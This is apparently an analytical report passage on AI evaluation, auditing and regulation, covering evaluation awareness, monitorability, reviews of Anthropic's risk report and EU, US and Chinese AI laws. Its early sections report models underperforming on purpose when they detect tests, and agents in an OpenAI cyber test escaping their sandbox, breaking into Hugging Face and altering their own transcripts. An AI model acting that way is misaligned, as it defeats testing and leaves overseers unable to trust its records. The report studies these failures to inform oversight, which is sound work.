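In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien describes how advanced models increasingly detect that someone is testing them. Some then do worse on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities, or appear more cooperative than they otherwise would.

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. Outputs can therefore reveal this kind of deception if someone collects them outside the test, though by then the product is already in use.

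Suppose an AI agent breaks a safety rule in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of tests. A tester would measure a violation rate of 0.05%, a twentieth of the real one. Running more tests of the same kind would narrow the margin of error around 0.05% without bringing the estimate closer to 1%.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and neither tried to sabotage safety research without prompting. The institute called this encouraging but could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they detected that they were being tested.

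Companies also use monitors, often other AI models, to watch what an agent does and read the reasoning it writes down as it works. This monitoring covers more than the finished output and can operate during real use. But UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make it possible are weakening. The institute had predicted this in May in *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, which drew on 25 expert interviews. The technical report behind the December findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that some changes came faster than the institute had expected.

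### What outside reviewers have been able to see

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims the company did not intend, a problem known as misalignment. It argued that severe misalignment which had escaped notice was very unlikely. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list four kinds of evidence for this:

- experience with the company's earlier models
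- experience with training processes that it had deliberately designed to be adversarial
- the training processes it used for the models in question
- its tests of those models' alignment

An outsider who saw only the models' answers could attempt the tests but would know little about the training. The four kinds of evidence also overlap. If the company's tests can't detect a certain kind of misalignment, its good experience with earlier models is also weak evidence that this kind is absent. The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

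METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

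Reassurance based on a model's limited abilities may not apply to a more capable model. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made METR's reviewers think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public version could not have known this. But METR was still reading Anthropic's own account of its evidence, and described its review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but did neither.

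METR had much more access for a second review, of how far AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which draws on extensive non-public data, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers move faster.

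Investigators may have even less to work with after an accident. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the inquiry. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, mainly the agents' written reasoning. METR found that the agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries. The investigators could not question the main model involved, and Henry found no sign in the published reports that anyone had examined its internal activity.

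### What access auditors need

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a company that tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It hopes to do this work itself, so it has a stake in the proposal. Still, many of the risks it describes depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testing the model cannot reveal those procedures.

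*Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (Apollo, 2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about whether a model would subvert the developer's control. Each claim requires different evidence.

| Claim | What an evaluator would need to see |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | The training data and records of what the developer rewarded |
| Demanding tests found no tendency towards it | The model, preferably at several stages of training |
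| The model never attempted it while the company used it internally | Logs of internal use |
| Monitors would notice reasoning about it | The monitors and the results of tests on them |

Only the second claim is mainly about testing the model, and none of the four requires an evaluator to interpret individual weights.

An auditor who has a model's weights may not be able to make sense of them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", as Henry reports. In the AuditBench results, too, asking many varied questions worked better than looking inside the model. METR had extensive access to Anthropic, but said that much of the redacted evidence it saw there had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

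One good reason not to make a model's release depend on an inspection of its weights is that an inspector could not reliably say what a passing result meant, and the company might treat it as proof of safety. Giving more people access to the weights also makes theft more likely, although auditors could reduce that risk by working on the company's own computers.

The objection is weaker against access to records. An inspector can check which model generated a set of training data, or whether the developer used a particular song, without knowing how the weights encode either. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood, but an inspector can check whether a monitor was running without any new science. The system OpenAI was using to monitor models' written reasoning when it reported on the Hugging Face incident had not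 been running during the incident. OpenAI said the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

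## Do today's AI laws target outputs or systems?

As of December 2026, the main AI laws in the United States, the EU and China cover both outputs and systems. It is often hard to tell what a law requires from what triggers it. For example, a rule about synthetic images may require a company to redesign its image generator. Laws also differ in whether they let an inspector demand a company's training records or monitoring logs.

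| Law | Trigger | Main duty | Who must comply | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | An intimate image of a real person, published without consent | Do not publish it; remove it within 48 hours of a valid request | Anyone who publishes; online platforms | Since May 2025; platforms since May 2026 |
| Labelling measures (China) | Content made with AI | Add labels and check for them | AI providers, platforms and users | Since September 2025 |
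| AI Act, Article 50 (EU) | Content made with AI, or contact with an AI system | Mark content and inform people | Providers and deployers | Since August 2026; marking by older systems since December 2, 2026 |
| AI Act, ban on "nudifiers" (EU) | A system meant to make such images, or one that foreseeably can and lacks safeguards | Do not sell it, or use it for that purpose | Providers and deployers | Since December 2, 2026 |
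| AI Act, high-risk rules (EU) | Intended purpose, such as hiring | Manage risks, document the system and allow human oversight | Mostly providers | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk (EU) | High capability, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Test the model, reduce risks and report incidents | Model developers | Since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties limited to developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Developers | Since January 2026 |
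| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar to SB 53 | Similar, with faster incident reports | Large developers | From January 2027 |

Of these laws, only the TAKE IT DOWN Act lets an authority act on an output without knowing anything about what produced it.

### Two laws on fake sexual images

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. The law covers real photographs and realistic forgeries, whether the forger used AI or ordinary editing software. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a child. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

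The company whose software made the image has no duties under this law. Victims must first discover the image, and by then other people may have copied it. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, generated large numbers of sexualised images of real people. Platforms could delete those images one at a time, but that would not stop Grok from making more.

The EU went further by banning some of the systems themselves. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's general AI law from 2024. Providers may not put a system on the market whose purpose is to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems with other purposes if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from them without significant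 technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Although the ban defines the harm by the output, the regulator has to judge the system. Possible safeguards listed in the omnibus include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and results. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent illegal images or make them sufficiently unlikely. One illegal image therefore doesn't prove a breach, and the regulator needs some estimate of how often the safeguards fail.

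Deployers, the organisations and professionals who use AI systems in their work, break the ban only if they use a system to make this material. A person who makes a fake image for private reasons is not a deployer under the AI Act, so prosecutors would have to use criminal law instead.

### Labels on AI-generated content

China's labelling measures took effect on September 1, 2025. Companies offering generative AI must put a hidden label in a file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with it. If the content could mislead the public, they must also add a label that people can see or hear.

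Platforms then check what users upload. If the metadata identifies a video as AI-generated, the platform has to tell viewers. If the metadata contains no label but the user declares that AI made the video, the platform describes it as possibly AI-generated. If there is no label or declaration but the platform detects traces of AI, it describes the video as suspected to be AI-generated. Users can ask a provider for a copy without a visible label, but they then become responsible for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

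DLA Piper (2026) counts four transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act, two for providers and two for deployers. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or sort people by biometric data, and must disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. A newspaper doesn't have to label such text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

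The first duty also applies to AI agents. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, an agent should tell the people it deals with that it is artificial and whom it is acting for.

Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026, but the omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2 to add machine-readable marks. Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

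A labelling duty depends on how the content was made. If a camera and an image generator produce identical pictures of a flooded street, only the generated one needs a label. An inspector can't tell which one that is from the pictures alone, just as an inspector can't identify some gene-edited plants by examining them.

Regulators depend on providers to mark AI outputs at the source. The European Commission tells providers to meet their transparency duties before they put a system on the market, and says the marks must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. An inspector would check whether a generator marks every picture and whether the mark survives cropping or compression. The marking rule in Article 50 of the EU AI Act therefore regulates the system, although it is about outputs.

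A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers can comply. It generally calls for several layers of marking, according to Faegre Drinker. A provider might combine metadata with a watermark in the image, because a screenshot loses the metadata but may keep the watermark. About 190 organisations had signed the code by July 31, according to Paul, Weiss, a law firm. Those that have not signed must show regulators that their own methods are adequate. Paul, Weiss adds that the Commission has kept its technical advice very general and that no single method works for everything.

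A mark doesn't show whether the content is true. An accurate weather warning written by a chatbot may need a mark, while a false one written by a person doesn't.

### High-risk uses in the EU

Most of the AI Act's detailed requirements depend on a system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider specifies, including in instructions and advertising. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples of high-risk uses, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan.

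The AI Act regulates systems as well as their uses. When a system's purpose makes it high-risk, most of the duties concern the system itself. The provider must manage its risks, check the quality of its training and testing data, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it.

The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so a triage tool for hospitals would need all of this work. A general chatbot whose provider doesn't offer it for medical purposes would usually fall outside the high-risk category, even if it gave the user with the violent headache the same advice as the triage tool.

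A business can't always avoid the rules by buying a general-purpose tool. If an employer repurposes a general chatbot to rank job applicants, the employer can become the provider of a high-risk system. The omnibus then requires the original provider to share documentation, disclose known weaknesses and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service may therefore exempt the company that knows the system best from having to help.

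These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, for the uses the Act lists, but the omnibus moved the date to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys, the date moved from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028. The law firm Cooley explains that the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready.

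Even then, a system already on the market will be mostly exempt from the requirements unless its design changes significantly. A company could release a CV-screening tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same version to new customers for years. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030. The exemption is less useful for tools that companies update every few weeks, since an update may count as a significant change.

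Members of the European Parliament approved the omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus mainly gave the EU more time. The delay left the Act's basic approach intact, but one amendment lets companies, in exceptional cases and under strict conditions, process sensitive personal data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias in more kinds of AI systems than before. This addresses a problem that auditors of hiring tools have met in New York, where they often lack data on applicants' race.

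Coverage under the EU's GMO law depends first on the breeder's technique, whereas the AI Act's high-risk rules mostly apply because of a system's intended use.

Technique still matters, because the Act covers only AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs. Suppose an employer rejects everyone with a two-year gap in their career. A model that learned to do this could be a high-risk system, but a spreadsheet that follows one fixed rule would normally be outside the Act. The rejected applicants would be equally badly off either way, but if the employer had used the spreadsheet, they would have to rely on discrimination law.

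### The EU's rules for the largest models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which apply however customers use the models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, training compute above 10²³ FLOP is one sign that a model is general-purpose, provided it can also generate language, or images or video from text. A model with 3 billion weights trained on 6 trillion tokens would just exceed that figure, so the category includes fairly small models.

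Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into this group if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risks.

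activeMind.legal's *Article 55* gives the main duties for these models. Their providers must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and document and report serious incidents. In addition, the Act requires them to protect the model against theft and other attacks. These duties cover risks from developing a model as well as from using it.

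A code of practice from July 2025 sets out steps for meeting these general duties. Its safety chapter lists four risks that developers should examine in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signing doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies with the law, but a company can show compliance by relying on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate, or in another way.

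The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. The omnibus did not postpone either date. With some exceptions, it made the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for supervising systems built by the same corporate group that developed the underlying general-purpose model. For example, the office supervises both ChatGPT and the OpenAI models behind it. If an unrelated company builds a recruitment service on one of those models, a national authority generally supervises the service and the AI Office supervises the model.

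For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises, copy its records, and order it to preserve data and provide access and explanations. It can also appoint independent experts to help. To make a company cooperate, it can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day.

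China relies more on testing a system's answers. A company must pass a security assessment before launching a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Under a technical document from 2024, the company must draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and the service must answer at least 90% of them acceptably. This requirement regulates the system by sampling its outputs. A service could pass a 1,000-question test with 100 unacceptable answers, although its failure rate in ordinary use should be lower because the questions are meant to provoke bad answers.

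### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed the more demanding SB 1047. Since January 1, 2026, it has applied to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting the compute used for later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

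The EU's threshold is ten times lower and has no revenue test. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU would presume that this model poses systemic risk, but the model would not bring its developer under SB 53, whatever the company's revenue.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Before releasing a new model, the developer must publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. It must also summarize for the state its assessments of risks from models it uses internally.

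Under SB 53, a company writes its own safety framework, and the law sets no required level of safety for its models. California can fine the company up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its framework. Coglianese and Lazer would call this management-based regulation. Its weakness is that a company can write a vague framework with few specific commitments to enforce.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It defines these incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not if it occurs in a test designed to bring it out. No injuries were reported when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging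 Face's systems in July 2026, so the duty to report would probably have depended on the deception rule.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to make it more like SB 53. The amended law applies from January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers.

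Neither law would help the user with the headache much, because bad medical advice to one person isn't a catastrophic risk, even when it comes from a model that both laws cover.

### Federal pre-emption of state laws

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and other agencies to pressure states through federal funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 remained in force.

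In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would pre-empt some state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes these as laws related to AI development. By that description, the bill would be more likely to pre-empt SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which regulate how companies develop models, than a state ban on publishing fake intimate images.

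Members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but Congress had not passed a general law pre-empting state AI rules by early December. A developer therefore can't assume that New York's law will be pre-empted before January.

### Why free-speech law limits output rules

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that regulate speech, and many AI outputs are words or pictures that a person wants to publish. If a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually ask whether the government has a compelling reason and has chosen the least restrictive way to pursue it. Few laws pass this test. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, holding that falsehood alone doesn't remove protection. Exceptions to this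 protection include fraud, defamation and child sexual abuse material.

California tested these limits with two 2024 laws on election deepfakes. AB 2839 banned people from knowingly distributing certain deceptive election content and let recipients sue. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such content. Christopher Kohls, who had posted an AI-made parody of a Kamala Harris campaign video, challenged both laws, and X and other companies joined the litigation.

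A federal judge struck down AB 2839 in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment. He found that the law restricted speech based on its content when the state had less restrictive options, such as answering false claims with accurate ones. The law exempted parody only if it carried a label as large as the biggest text in the video, and Kohls argued that such a label would fill his screen. The same judge rejected AB 2655 that month because it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that generally prevents courts from treating platforms as the publishers of what their users post.

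These district court rulings don't bind other courts, but they suggest why a general ban on false AI content would be vulnerable to legal challenge in the United States. A regulator might easily find a deepfake and still be unable to punish anyone for publishing it.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act has better prospects in court because it protects privacy and covers a narrow kind of image. State supreme courts in Illinois, Minnesota and Vermont have upheld laws against publishing real intimate images without consent, though courts have less experience with forgeries. Critics worry more about the 48-hour deadline, since a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith faces no liability, while one that leaves up an illegal image may face a penalty.

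Rules on systems can also raise free-speech problems if they force companies to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A developer could use that ruling against a transparency law like SB 53. The argument would be weaker against a duty to report a safety incident, because the company would be reporting facts, not its opinion about controversial speech.

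### Suing over a chatbot's design

Product liability gives injured people a way to sue over a chatbot even if no law bans particular answers. Under a common US test, a product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. For a chatbot, the alternative might be an age check, a limit on conversation length or a response that directs a suicidal user to human help.

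The leading case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google. She alleged that Character.AI lacked adequate protections for children and that its design led users to treat the characters as real people.

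Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' messages. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the case, saying she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the messages were speech. She also let product liability claims continue where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expression in it. On this reasoning, Garcia could sue over the missing age checks even if she couldn't sue over a fictional character's opinions.

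Design and expression are hard to separate in practice. A jury would need to read the messages to decide whether a safer design would have prevented them, and changing a chatbot's design often means changing what it writes. No higher court reviewed the ruling, because the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026.

State governments have since brought their own cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say that ChatGPT, among other things, encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different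 age groups and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

A legal claim over misleading safety statements may be easier to defend against a free-speech challenge than a ban on bad advice, because the First Amendment doesn't protect false commercial advertising. A court hearing the claim would compare what OpenAI told customers with how its system behaved.

In the broadest suit, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. Their case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division doesn't depend on any harmful output. The nonprofits sued under California's laws against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' own warnings that the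 technology could threaten humanity.

The nonprofits face at least two obstacles. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law generally have to show that they lost money or property, which is difficult when the harm has not happened yet. The companies can also point out that California's legislature considered the dangers of frontier models in SB 53 and chose to require safety frameworks and incident reports without prohibiting development.

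## What goes wrong when the law targets the system?

California, New York and the EU all use training compute to decide which frontier models, the most capable of their time, face their strictest rules. Critics say compute is a poor guide to danger, and some doubt that regulating models can make AI safe at all. Most of their objections concern rules on the model. These objections are weaker against rules on the whole system, because a provider can see how people use its chatbot and change the filters and tools around the model.

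### Rules that cover every use

A general-purpose model may write a story that is unsuitable for children, a contract that cites a nonexistent law, or code that hackers can exploit. Wang and colleagues argue that a rule covering all of the model's uses has to leave out the details that make each one risky. The uses have little in common beyond technical features, such as the model's size and training compute, so legislators fall back on those. They call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

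One general law makes more sense for older AI tools that screen job applicants, borrowers or tenants. They all make decisions about people, so they raise similar concerns about discrimination and the right to an explanation.

The objection is strong for harms that depend on the task, but some dangers are the same whatever customers do with a model. A thief who copies the weights gets all of the model's abilities, so a duty to guard them doesn't need to depend on whether customers use the model for legal work or fiction. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a tendency to deceive people would probably develop during training, and that users could do little to detect it.

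Rules on uses can also be too broad. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill discussed by Ball and Ramakrishnan, would have required impact assessments for AI systems that influence "consequential" decisions such as hiring. The bill defined these decisions so broadly that a company might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad.

### Whether a model can be safe by itself

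In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more basic objection, that whether an output is dangerous usually depends on facts the model doesn't have.

Narayanan and Kapoor give phishing as one example, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link. The email may say only that a project deadline is close and that the recipient should click for details. The harmful part is the web page, which is never shown to the model. A model that refused to write such emails would have to refuse ordinary business emails too. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on defences at the point where attackers use the outputs, such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites.

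They make a similar point about disinformation. According to research they cite, true but misleading posts on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false ones did. A propagandist could therefore ask a strictly accurate model to summarise news stories, then add the misleading context separately.

The essay allows for exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so it makes sense to train models to refuse requests for them. The essay also sets aside cases where people rely on bad medical advice, and accepts that studying models makes sense in those cases. Its argument therefore doesn't justify skipping tests of the model in the headache case, although the trial by Bean and colleagues showed that testing the model alone is not enough.

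Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some precautions belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, which would be a rule on the system. They point out that an analyst who reviews hundreds of requests from one account has much more information than a model judging a single request.

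More recently, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) treat alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended, as one defence among many. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence. A hospital that can keep treating patients during a cyberattack, for example, is safer whichever model the attacker used. But resilience takes time to build, and the 2024 essay concedes that defences outside the model place a burden on the rest of society. If developers had to test their models, the results could at least show hospitals what to prepare for.

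### Training compute as a sign of danger

Developers keep finding ways to train models more efficiently. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a capability takes C₀ operations today and the yearly factor is r, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ

A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about two years at the slow end of that range, or about seven months at the fast end. To keep covering that capability, a legislature would have to cut its threshold to a tenth in the same time.

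*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out one way to measure this progress. It fits the equation

C = k log F + b

where C is now a model's capability score, F is its training compute, k is the gain from using more compute, and b reflects how good the training methods are. Suppose that ten times as much compute adds 10 points to the score, while better methods add 5 points a year. A developer could then match last year's score with about a third of the compute (10⁻⁰·⁵ ≈ 0.32). The main analysis leaves out distilled models in order to isolate the relationship between compute and capability at the frontier. Distillation is also one of the easier ways to stay below a threshold, so the method may understate what a threshold misses.

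Compute used after training creates another gap. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold rules and finds that none imposes a duty based on the compute a model uses to answer. In its hypothetical example, a task that needs a model trained with 10²⁶ operations to do in a single pass might need only 10²⁴ training operations if the model can reason for longer or generate many answers and choose among them.

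Regulators also have to decide what counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to include the compute that generates artificial training data, and whether a run that fails and restarts counts twice. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a teacher model and 4 × 10²⁵ to train a student model on its answers. Neither reaches 10²⁶ alone, but the student passes it if its total includes the teacher's training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting the teacher, and warns that looser rules would let developers hide large parts of their work from oversight. If states choose different rules, the same model could be covered in only some of them.

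A fixed compute threshold also covers more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. Legislators tried to prevent this in SB 1047 by adding a condition that the training compute cost at least $100 million. This would have exempted models that cost less to train, but the bill could still have covered harmless models that cost more.

According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), some researchers support well-designed compute thresholds, some want to avoid them, and others would use them only alongside closer measures of risk. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) takes the third view. It would use compute to set a minimum level of regulation, which tests for dangerous capabilities could raise. A small model that gave real help with biological weapons would then face strict rules despite its low training compute.

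Someone still has to test the small models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if discovering a dangerous property brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, develop a definition based on capabilities. Government testing would weaken the incentive not to look, provided the testers could get access to models that developers hadn't volunteered.

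Compute is still useful for deciding which developers to question first, because a regulator can estimate it before training begins. But falling below a compute threshold is poor evidence that a model is safe.

### Models that change after approval

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, which developers call fine-tuning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says this typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. A regulator might approve a model partly because it refuses to help with cyberattacks, and a user could then train it to stop refusing.

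*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes a regulator who makes a well-informed decision about the original model but never sees the modified one. Requiring new approval for every change would be impractical, because developers constantly adjust their models, mostly in minor ways. Some researchers are trying to make model weights harder to alter for harmful purposes, but Carpenter and Ezell consider it an open question how far this can solve the problem.

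A regulator could address some of the risk before a model's weights are published by having testers fine-tune the model and judging the worst version they can produce. This would show what a moderately skilled user could do with the weights, but the regulator might end up blocking many useful models, because almost any capable model can be made to do something harmful.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest asking how much publishing a model adds to the risk from tools people already have. In 2024 they reported that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but substantial risk in fake intimate images. The finding about software flaws predates the models that led the US government to commission a test of cyber abilities in 2026, so a regulator would need to repeat the comparison.

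None of this is a strong objection to regulating a model that stays on its developer's servers. The developer can watch for misuse and knows when the weights change, and a law can require it to report important changes.

### Approval on the pattern of medicines

Some people want an AI agency that works like the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell call the FDA's method "approval regulation." A company must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow its release. They argue that this method works for medicines because of conditions that frontier AI only partly meets.

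| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A defined product | Usually one molecule | Developers and customers keep modifying models and adding other software |
| Visible producers | Companies register the drugs they test on people | The main developers are known, but many other firms adapt their models |
| Measurable harms | Doctors know to look for liver damage, for example, and can measure it | Some harms may be ones nobody has imagined |
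| Visible testing | Regulators follow the trials | Developers test in private and document the results inconsistently |

The third condition is especially hard to meet because testers can look only for failures they have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests of financial firms before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Requiring approval at release, as with drugs, would also come too late for some AI risks. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and harms nobody, but someone can steal an unreleased model, and its developer may already be using it internally. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval before a large training run, though the regulator would then have to decide before there was a model to test.

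Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centres may be able to detect it, and the expense may keep the number of developers small. Carpenter argued in an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that approval is easier with fewer producers, and that governments might be able to try parts of an approval system and reverse them. If training becomes cheap enough for many small laboratories, regulators could lose both the ability to detect it and the small number of developers.

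Approval also gives companies a lasting reason to cooperate with the regulator. A drug company earns most from its newest products, so it wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. AI developers release new models even more often, which could give a regulator similar influence.

Drug regulation is weaker once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had made 85 commitments to carry out further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled only 26. An AI regulator would depend even more on this kind of follow-up, because providers keep changing their systems.

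### American approvals without published criteria

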